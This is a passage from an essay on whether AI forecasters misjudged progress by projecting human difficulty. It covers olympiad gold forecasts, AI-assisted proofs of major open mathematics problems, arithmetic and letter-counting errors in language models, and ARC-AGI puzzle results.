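If these feelings about difficulty come from how hard people find a task, they are a form of human projection. But the surveys didn't collect reasons for the dates, and one change in the answers suggests otherwise. Between 2016 and 2022, most of the expected dates moved later, but the date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027 and the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. By 2022, researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam competitors in the same year that it learned to fold laundry. They had therefore dropped much of the human order of difficulty before ChatGPT and the first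 reasoning models came out.

### The olympiad gold medal

Forecasters made unusually many dated predictions about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The largest set comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are known. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would achieve a gold-medal performance by 2025, when one did, so both groups' median dates were well after that year.

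In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from early 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano negotiated a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his warnings about AI, on how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of success. Christiano put only 4% on a stricter version that required AI to solve the hardest problem.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast |
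|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Yudkowsky | 16% for gold by the end of 2025 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% for gold by 2025 |
| 2022 | Domain experts | 8.6% for gold by 2025 |
| March 2025 | 15 people on Metaculus | Median of November 2025 for a publicly available language model |
| 12 July 2025 | Traders on a prediction market | 45% for gold by the end of 2025 |

The last two rows come from the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* and from a copy of the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. When Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal result in 2024, one commenter on that market wrote "It's over". Three days before the 2025 contest, traders still put the chance of gold slightly below 50%.

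The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) contest took place on 15 and 16 July. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted beforehand that no AI system had yet achieved a score equivalent to gold. Within days of the contest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the contestants did, with no tools or internet. OpenAI also claimed that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for the olympiad.

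By then, the gold medal was a smaller step than the 2022 forecasts suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* treats it as a developer finally realising existing potential. The evaluation project MathArena gave the same problems to models that were already public. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved a problem of medium difficulty in its best of four attempts, but received only partial credit on two problems rated easier for human contestants. So even among olympiad problems, the model's order of difficulty differed slightly from the human one, although the evaluators thought minor logical slips had cost it full marks on the two easier problems.

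### How the systems learned to write proofs

Much of this progress came from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. The method needs many scores, so it works best when a computer can supply them.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. If the answer is a number, a program can instantly find the successful attempt, and the model can learn from it. But to find a correct proof written in ordinary language, a mathematician may have to read 100 arguments, most of them wrong and many of them plausible, and nobody could do that for millions of attempts.

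One way around this is to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains that such proofs are more trustworthy than a reasoning model's prose, which may sound logical when it isn't. In 2025, the start-up Harmonic published Lean proofs of five of the six olympiad problems, and ByteDance solved four. Their systems took days and needed the questions rewritten in a form they could handle.

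OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in prose within the time limit. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three had set out only a few months earlier to train a model that could think for hours and write proofs. Google DeepMind also used reinforcement learning, training its model on multi-step problems, and gave it a collection of good solutions and general hints about olympiad problems.

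None of this depends much on how hard people find the mathematics. An olympiad problem that defeats nearly everyone can still have a solution that is easy to check, and a computer can make a million attempts at it. A robot learning to fold shirts has to practise with real cloth, or with a simulation that may be wrong. It is at least plausible that this difference did more than human difficulty to determine which milestone came first, and it may also help to predict others.

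Research mathematics is harder to check unless the proof is in Lean. In 2026, the First Proof project gave AI systems ten problems from mathematicians' own research and asked 30 experts to grade the solutions. One of the organisers said that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

### From contest problems to open ones

The seven Millennium Prize Problems are among the most famous in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000 and offers $1 million for a solution to each. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one.

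OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a solution to a second Millennium Prize Problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

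OpenAI began by giving separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some asking for a proof that the fluid's motion stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution and passed useful ideas between the groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

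The agents also built on human work, as mathematicians do in most of their proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general strategy, in which an infinite series of well-behaved flows combines into one that breaks down. Their version needed an outside force that was not smooth. The agents completed the remaining step, which was to make the force smooth.

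Navier–Stokes took 10,000 agents, but the results that followed took much less computing. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from a model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and that nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt. The model's success rate on these open problems was perhaps one in ten, which is far from reliable but plenty for producing "publishable theorems".

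On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. He wrote the proof with the company's model Claude, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

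| Result | Announced in 2026 | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 8 September | Checked in Lean; the Clay Institute called it "apparently" settled and began an unhurried review |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Many checked in Lean, the rest awaiting human readers |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Certified in Lean on 21 November; nobody had read the whole proof |
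| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | 20 November | Not yet checkable, because the authors had not released a file of numerical data |

Most of these details come from Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. A Lean check covers only the exact statement entered, so people must still confirm that the statement is the right one. For the Riemann hypothesis, reviewers compared the statement with the definition already in Lean's shared mathematical library. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also recompiled all 175,187 files and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

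That leaves very little room for an error in the Riemann proof. For formal recognition, Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December, the institute had not decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on AI could win the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

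Many mathematicians were unhappy about how this happened. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related fluid equations with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts he had kept in its software, which the company denies. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes an open letter in which more than two dozen Fields medalists warned that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. These complaints about credit and understanding are serious, but they don't change when AI became able to produce such proofs.

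### What forecasters wrote about the Millennium problems

About a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The median answers of 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025).

Some of these reasons clearly appealed to human difficulty. One mathematician contrasted the olympiad, where gifted teenagers spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, with Millennium problems, which "can consume entire careers without a solution". Another expert thought AI's new results would be very easy for top mathematicians. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

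The base rate in that last argument comes from human attempts. It measures how often mathematicians solve these problems, so a forecaster who applies it to AI is assuming that machines will find them similarly hard. This is a defensible starting point, since nearly every proof until then had come from people, but it is a weak reason to stay near 10% once machines are improving quickly.

Other sceptics gave reasons specific to AI. Some thought that language models only match patterns and that AI would need an entirely new design. One noted that reinforcement learning requires problems that can be scored, and doubted that anyone could create these for mathematics beyond the level of human experts. Several pointed out that AI systems then solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. This was the right kind of evidence,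 but it quickly went out of date. By September 2026, the best model solved nearly all of a corrected version of that tier.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland brings up Moravec's paradox and says that problems that seem extremely hard to him might be relatively easy for a machine with enormous computing power. He calls his own sense of difficulty a bias that he has to keep out of his forecast. If he turned out to be wrong, he thought he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it.

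For the mathematics milestone, Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the median of both experts and superforecasters. He expected robotaxis to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. His reasons for the lower robotaxi figure were mostly about regulation and manufacturing, and he raised his mathematics forecast mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that a solution might be a year and a half away. His example shows that a forecaster can know about the bias, but it is weak evidence that knowing about it made his forecasts differ from the panel's.

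### Other explanations for the misses

Some forecasters may have read the questions strictly. Mayland took "solved" to mean accepted by the Clay Institute, which can't happen until two years after publication, so he gave only 2% for 2027. On that reading he will be right, since even a proof published on the day of OpenAI's announcement could not be accepted before September 2028. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) also has strict criteria, requiring an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed publication. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median date given by its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Such rules can explain several years of apparent error on the Millennium problems, but much less on the olympiad, where grading takes days.

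Underestimating the speed of AI progress in general would also make the predicted dates for mathematics too late. The 2022 tournament supports this explanation, because AI exceeded expectations on every benchmark with a known result.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
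| Its score on MATH, contest problems with short answers | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were least surprised by reading comprehension and most surprised by the olympiad, as one would expect if they relied on human difficulty. But the probabilities in different rows aren't strictly comparable, because each depends on how high a score AI happened to reach. The table does show that forecasters were too cautious about all four. Later, AI's results on a set of hard coding problems also exceeded most forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This result doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because hard programming is also a rare human skill.

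The tournament's results don't fit well with the explanation that forecasters make such misses by extending old trends too faithfully. Across all resolved questions, a simple rule that extended the current trend did better than individual superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the rule benefited from many questions about things that change slowly, so it might not have done as well on AI alone. The olympiad also had no real trend to extend in 2022, since no system had come close to a medal.

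A better excuse is that nobody in the tournament could have known about reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and were suited to exactly this kind of problem. Forecasts rose afterwards, and by March 2025 the Metaculus median for a public model was only eight months away. But it was possible to get close without foreseeing the method. In the same summer as the tournament, the researchers in Grace's second survey, who didn't know about reasoning models either, expected AI to match the best Putnam competitors by 2027.

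In the first survey, the forecast for theorems was 40 years too late. Researchers in 2016 had the overall pace about right, so this must be mainly an error about order. The surprise of reasoning models doesn't explain the survey very well either. The researchers may have had technical reasons for the error, because the neural networks of the time were good at recognising images and bad at long chains of logic. But they also had technical knowledge about poker, and their forecast for it was right even though they ignored the rarity of the skill.

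Dreyfuss and Raux's model of projection predicts roughly this, because the researchers knew how close machines were to winning at poker but had little evidence about proving theorems except how hard people find it. On that evidence, they expected in 2016 that machines would take 45 years longer to prove a theorem than to fold a shirt well.

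## Exact arithmetic and letter counting

It is easy to expect too much of AI at simple sums and letter counts, although forecasters expected too little of it in advanced mathematics. A pocket calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and a language model runs on a far more powerful computer, so people may assume that the model should calculate perfectly too.

This intuition confuses two kinds of arithmetic. The chip reliably adds and multiplies the numbers set by training, but those operations are not the sum the user typed. The user's digits enter the network as tokens, and the trained numbers determine how the network turns them into an answer. If training hasn't produced a correct method for addition, the chip will accurately carry out an incorrect one, just as it would run a spreadsheet with a mistake in a formula.

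*Close enough?* (2026) notes that language models have helped to solve olympiad problems and open research problems, yet calls them "notoriously unreliable at arithmetic". It describes this as unsurprising because the models are probabilistic, but randomness can't be the whole explanation. According to *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), research from 2023 found that accuracy dropped quickly as numbers got longer and needed more carrying. A small change to the numbers could turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the output had no randomness.

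### How a language model adds two numbers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. Nobody had programmed a method of addition into it. They found that training had produced two parallel paths.

One path estimates the rough size of the answer by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", which gives a sum near 92. The other path finds only the last digit. It works like a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

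In this simplified picture, the method works only if the rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95, so the answer would be wrong by exactly 10. Getting within 5 is easy when the sum is 95, but for a sum near 100 million, the estimate would have to be accurate to 0.000005%, so a model needs some other method for long numbers.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The model had learned from text how to produce such explanations, separately from learning to add.

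The last-digit path was also active in text that had nothing to do with sums. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal came out. When the researchers replaced the part that handles 6 + 9 with one that handles 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the path affects the answer. But the tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model and gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so other sums may work differently.

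### Why long multiplication goes wrong

To multiply two ten-digit numbers by the school method, you multiply each digit of one by each digit of the other, which makes 100 small products. If each product has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37% (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per product, that chance rises to about 90%. The additions and carries that follow can also introduce errors.

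*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that the same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy very valuable. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. Like Ord's half-life model, the calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant over a long task, but it didn't in the paper's own experiments.

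A model can get the small products right and still add them incorrectly. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a tiny model's working for 983 × 43. The model split the problem into six products and got all of them right, but when it had to add them in a single step, it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

A model that must give the product without writing out any steps has to do the whole calculation inside the network. The middle digits are especially hard. In 1234 × 5678, the thousands digit depends on four small products (1 × 8, 2 × 7, 3 × 6 and 4 × 5) and on the carry from the columns to the right.

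In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to multiply. It was trained first to write out its working and then to answer without it. Internally, the model stored partial products and retrieved them to compute later digits. The researchers then found that a model could also learn multiplication if it was trained to predict the running sum as well as the answer.

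Even the spacing of the digits can matter. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a very small model learned to multiply four-digit numbers. It got 89% of the products exactly right when there was a space between digits, and 1% when there wasn't. A person would find the two formats equally hard.

Large models do better than these experimental ones, but they also reach a limit when they can't write out their working. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made models answer without written reasoning in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Given ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right. It solved almost none of the problems that combined five to seven arithmetic operations.

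### What written working adds

Written reasoning lets a model replace one very hard step with many easy ones, as people do on paper. Errors can still build up over those steps, but there are ways to limit them.

One way to make a long chain of steps more reliable is to check each result and try again if it fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, give a hypothetical example with 100 steps, in which the check rejects half of all attempts. If the model may try each step up to 12 times, and no more than 0.02% of the results that pass the check are wrong, the whole chain succeeds more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. The quality of the check is crucial because retrying can't fix a wrong result that has already passed.

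Another remedy is to do each step three times and take the majority answer. If a single attempt is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the majority is right 99.97% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 products in the long multiplication right would then rise from 37% to 97%. The real gain is probably smaller, since a model is likely to repeat some of its mistakes.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an openly downloadable model, compute MD5, which turns a text into a 32-character code. The model had to make 196 calls to small tools in the right order and carry four large numbers from each round to the next. One wrong digit anywhere makes the code wrong. At 99% accuracy per call, the model would succeed about 14% of the time.

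The model produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that gave an answer, or 62%, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per step. Another 71 runs never produced a code. Some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted, so the true success rate is unclear. The success rate fell sharply when the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning between steps.

In a harder version, other copies of the model replaced the exact tools and took majority votes on each calculation. Pai and Xian report high accuracy after voting on these calculations, which included adding numbers of up to ten digits. The copy that kept track of the four numbers caused most of the remaining failures. *LEAD* (2026) also recommends splitting long tasks into isolated steps, because models fail at long chains even when every step is simple.

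### Letters inside tokens

A person who counts the r's in "strawberry" looks at ten letters. A language model instead gets tokens, which *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) lists as "str", "raw" and "berry". Each token reaches the network as a number from a fixed list, and the number itself doesn't indicate that "berry" contains two r's. The model has this information only if it has learned how its tokens are spelled. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason models, until recently, confidently gave the wrong count.

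The way a word splits into tokens depends on how often sequences of letters occur in text, and it differs between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 tokens in one model and 9 in another.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is due to tokenization. *CharBench* (2025) found that models averaged 50.3% accuracy on questions about letters. When models counted a letter, their accuracy depended strongly on how often it occurred in the word, and less on how the word was split into tokens.

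Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, found a clearer effect when they asked open models how many characters a string contains. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that were a single token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Longer words take more tokens, so length could explain part of this, and a comparison with random strings of the same lengths is better evidence. Random strings break into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for English. Across all the tasks in the study, models did clearly better on one kind of string in 25 of 197 comparisons, and in 23 of those they did better on random strings.

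Both studies could be right, because counting one letter is a different task from counting all of them. Larni and colleagues also found no clear difference between the two kinds of string in most of their comparisons, so tokens are only part of the explanation.

Spelling the word out first avoids much of the problem, since the model then has each letter separately. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) asked six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each, with reasoning off and then on. Overall accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%. GPT-5.4 miscounted the w's in the made-up word "waspbewwy" all 100 times without reasoning and counted them correctly all 100 times with it.

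Two Claude models made no mistakes with reasoning on or off. With it off, they still spelled the word out in most of their answers, so they did the same work in the answer instead of in the reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini almost never spelled the word out when reasoning was off, and its accuracy was 32.6% without reasoning and 96% with it.

Five questions are too few to show how often these models miscount ordinary words. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) reports that users immediately tried "cranberry", which also has three, and were told it had one. TechRadar's writer tried it with GPT-5.5 and got two. He suspected that OpenAI had fixed only the famous example. That is possible, but the model may instead have answered without spelling the word out.

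Written reasoning doesn't help on every task with letters. In Larni and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Models also still can't count very long sequences reliably. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) estimated the longest sequence each model could count reliably at about 367 items for Gemini 3.7 Flash with reasoning, 212 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and 60 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit fell to 295 when it had to write the number in words, though this makes little difference to a person who has already counted.

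### Easy words that models missed

Models can also have trouble with letters when unscrambling words. In hand-picked examples from 2024, Zhou and colleagues show that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy".

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) systematically compares AI models with people on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Players make as many words as they can from seven letters. Letters can repeat, and every word must contain the central one. The researchers had results from 10,000 players for each puzzle, and they tested 39 AI configurations, each a combination of a model and its reasoning settings.

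| Word | Players who found it | Missed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| loll | 83.4% | 98.3% |
| illicit | 84.3% | 98.3% |
| acai | 84.2% | 97.4% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |

"Loll" and "illicit" each appeared in three puzzles, for a total of 117 AI attempts per word. A miss rate of 98.3% means that only two of the 117 succeeded. Weak models alone don't explain this result. Thirty of the configurations were versions of Qwen3, a family of fairly small open models, but the other nine, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, also failed in at least 25 of their 27 attempts at each word. GPT-5-mini found 68% of all the words at its best setting, so it was not generally bad at the game.

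Several things make the contrast look sharper than it is. The researchers picked these words from about 2,000 because the gap was so large. The players could also use hints, such as a list of the first two letters of the remaining words. The researchers ran Qwen3 with a setting that discourages repeated tokens, which may have made it less likely to produce words such as "papa".

Tuck and Verma suggest that models favour typical letter patterns and so overlook words with doubled or repeated letters, but they didn't test this. None of the models' final answers contained a word with a forbidden letter, so trouble following the rule about letters doesn't explain the missed words. Across all the words, the rank correlation between human and machine difficulty was 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model, so the words that few people found were also somewhat harder for the models, despite the striking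 exceptions.

### What calculators and code change

A calculator or a short program removes errors in the calculation itself, but the model still has to use the tool when needed and give it the right input. In Pai and Xian's main experiment, the tools never made a mistake. Runs went wrong when the model passed a tool the wrong number, most often because it had mixed up the four numbers while moving them to their new places for the next round.

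A single program for the whole procedure would avoid most of these errors, because the model would no longer have to keep track of the numbers itself. Code also helps with letters. Larni and colleagues asked models to copy out the characters between two given positions in a text of several hundred words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time, while one line of code does this perfectly.

Models also need to judge when to use a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests this with arithmetic problems ranging from 20 + 20 to the product of an 11-digit and a 12-digit number. According to *Close enough?*, commercial models often use tools for large calculations, but the paper doesn't measure how often. Some researchers have tried to avoid the decision by building a calculator into the model, and *Sketchpad* (2026) cites an example.

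### Which system a forecast is about

In 2026, whether AI can work out a calculation with six nested operations depends on the setup. Qwen3.5-397B almost always fails when it answers at once, but it should succeed with a calculator. Ordinary computer programs have been able to do such calculations for decades. Letter counting depends on the setup in much the same way.

| Setup | Multiplication | Letter counting |
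|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, no tools | Qwen3.5-397B gets 90.6% of four-digit problems right | 33% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Reasoning on, no tools | Possible for longer numbers, but errors build up over the steps | 96% to 100% |
| Calculator or code | Exact if the model enters the right numbers | Exact if the model enters the right text |

The letter-counting figures come from Halimeh and colleagues' five questions. Neither they nor Baherwani and colleagues tested the newest models of late 2026, which may do better. Baherwani and colleagues turned off written reasoning, so their results don't show how many digits a leading model can multiply when it writes out its working. The evidence is clearer for small sums, since arithmetic was the easiest of Wang and colleagues' five puzzle families for models that could reason.

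A forecast about "language models" in general is too vague to score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that some small open models counted letters about as accurately as random guessing (33%). That same year, two Claude models made no mistakes on Halimeh and colleagues' questions. A forecast should specify the kind of model, the number of digits or letters, the required accuracy, and whether the model can use tools. Specifying "without reasoning" isn't enough, because some models still write out their working in the answer.

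### Whether people expected exactness

The evidence that people expected AI to be exact at such tasks is mostly anecdotal. Larni and colleagues write that users "often expect exact answers" to small questions about text, but they cite no survey. TechRadar mentions viral posts by people who were astonished that chatbots could solve complex equations and still miscount letters. Their astonishment suggests that they had expected better, but people who weren't surprised had little reason to post.

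The school mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux comes closer to a measurement, since many participants were certain that ChatGPT would succeed. But their estimates covered all kinds of school problems, so they don't show what people thought about exact calculation. By January 2025, Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* had tested several chatbots on questions about letter positions and advised care with any task that involves counting.

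None of this includes a dated forecast, so we can't say that letter counting came later than predicted, though we can say that the olympiad gold medal came earlier.

### What these cases say about the three views

Letter counting is evidence against the view that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for people and machines. Nearly every adult who can read can count the r's in a short word, yet GPT-5.5 failed at this in the same year that AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics. Human difficulty is a better guide within a single kind of task. For example, longer multiplications are harder for both people and language models, partly because there are more chances to make a mistake.

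Letter counting is easy for people and was hard for machines, but the evolutionary argument for the reversed order doesn't explain why. Moravec and Erdil expect machines to struggle with skills that evolution has had a very long time to improve. People have been writing for only a few thousand years, so by that reasoning letter counting should have been among the easy tasks for AI.

The third view, that machine difficulty has its own causes, fits these cases best. Tokens hide the letters, a network that doesn't write out its working has to do the whole task at once, and errors build up over a long chain of steps. Engineers can change each of these without changing how hard the task is for a person. Calculators do long multiplication easily, while language models without tools make mistakes on it, which fits Newell's point that different tasks are hard for different kinds of machine.

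## Simple visual puzzles and household chores

Letter counting became easy for most models once they spelled the word out before answering. AI systems also went from near-total failure to near-total success on abstract grid puzzles that people find easy, most recently within about six months. Folding laundry is easy for people too, but robots have been doing it in laboratories for years, and by early 2026 they were still slow and reliable only with simple items.

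### A grid puzzle step by step

The best-known puzzles of this kind are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which dates from 2019. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. Here is an invented example in which 0 is an empty cell, 1 is blue and 2 is red.

| | Before | After |
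|---|---|---|
| First example | 0111100 | 0111100 |
| | 0100100 | 0122100 |
| | 0111100 | 0111100 |
| Second example | 1110111 | 1110111 |
| | 1010100 | 1210100 |
| | 1110111 | 1110111 |
| Test | 1010111 | ? |
| | 1010101 | ? |
| | 1110101 | ? |
| | 0000111 | ? |

Empty cells turn red only if blue cells completely surround them. In the first example, the two empty cells inside a blue ring turn red, which would also fit a rule of filling every blue shape. In the second example, however, the shape on the right has an opening and stays empty. In the test grid, the shape on the left is open at the top and doesn't change, while the two cells inside the closed shape on the right turn red. The rows of the answer are 1010111, 1010121, 1110121 and 0000111.

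People see such a grid as a picture and notice a closed ring at once. Language models usually receive it as rows of numbers, much like the table.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on the newest version of the puzzles, explains that a system can do well at a familiar task because it has memorised similar cases. The puzzles are therefore meant to measure how efficiently a system picks up something new. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples. Solving it requires no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas, such as that an object stays the same when it moves or that one thing can be inside another.

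The foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". When AI systems catch up, the foundation designs a harder version. Because the puzzles are deliberately chosen for this contrast, they are, by Narayanan's selection argument, poor evidence of how human and machine difficulty are related in general. They are better evidence of how long such a contrast lasts.

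"Easy for humans" also needs qualification. A puzzle from the first version takes people about 30 seconds on average, but one from the second takes about five minutes. The foundation reports that people can solve all the puzzles in the later versions, but this means only that at least one person solved each puzzle. Some of these puzzles may defeat a much larger share of people than counting the r's in "strawberry" does.

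### The record of the three versions

| Date | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 20%, competition winner | | |
| 2024 | 53.5%, competition entry; 88%, o3-preview | | |
| 2025 | 87.5%, Gemini 3 Deep Think | 24%, competition winner | |
| March 2026 | | | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | 97.5%, Claude Opus 5 | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5 |
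| September 2026 | | | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra |

The competition entries and the commercial models ran under different conditions, so the table is a better guide to the overall trend than to any single step. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models made little progress on the first version until they learned to reason before answering, and those that didn't reason first still did poorly on it in March 2026. This reasoning was expensive at first. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), o3-preview cost $200 per puzzle to reach 75%, while Gemini 3 Pro later reached the same score for 49 cents.

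ARC-AGI-3 replaces the single puzzle with a small game on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the goal or the controls. The player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and use what they learned in earlier levels to solve later ones.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a completed level is found by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed and squaring the result, with a maximum of 1. A score of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that a system won one game in 200. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on a level, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The foundation planned to stop agents at about five times the person's count, so a total below 1% implies that the systems completed very few levels, except perhaps the introductory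 ones, which count least.

The foundation seems to have changed its human baseline. The Decoder describes it as the second-best of ten first-time players, but in September it was the median player who finished the level. The best score at launch was first reported as 0.37% and revised to 0.5% in the April version of the paper, a difference that hardly matters compared with the rise to 62.7%.

### Two ways to misjudge the puzzles

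In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. Someone who goes by human difficulty would expect a model that solves open mathematical problems to find these games trivial. OpenAI was "puzzled" by the score, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because the same model had solved the longstanding cycle double cover conjecture. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto asked how a model that plays around with famous open problems could fail at games that he and his readers could beat fairly easily. Both reactions came after the result, so they aren't forecasts, but they suggest that OpenAI and Alberto had expected a higher score.

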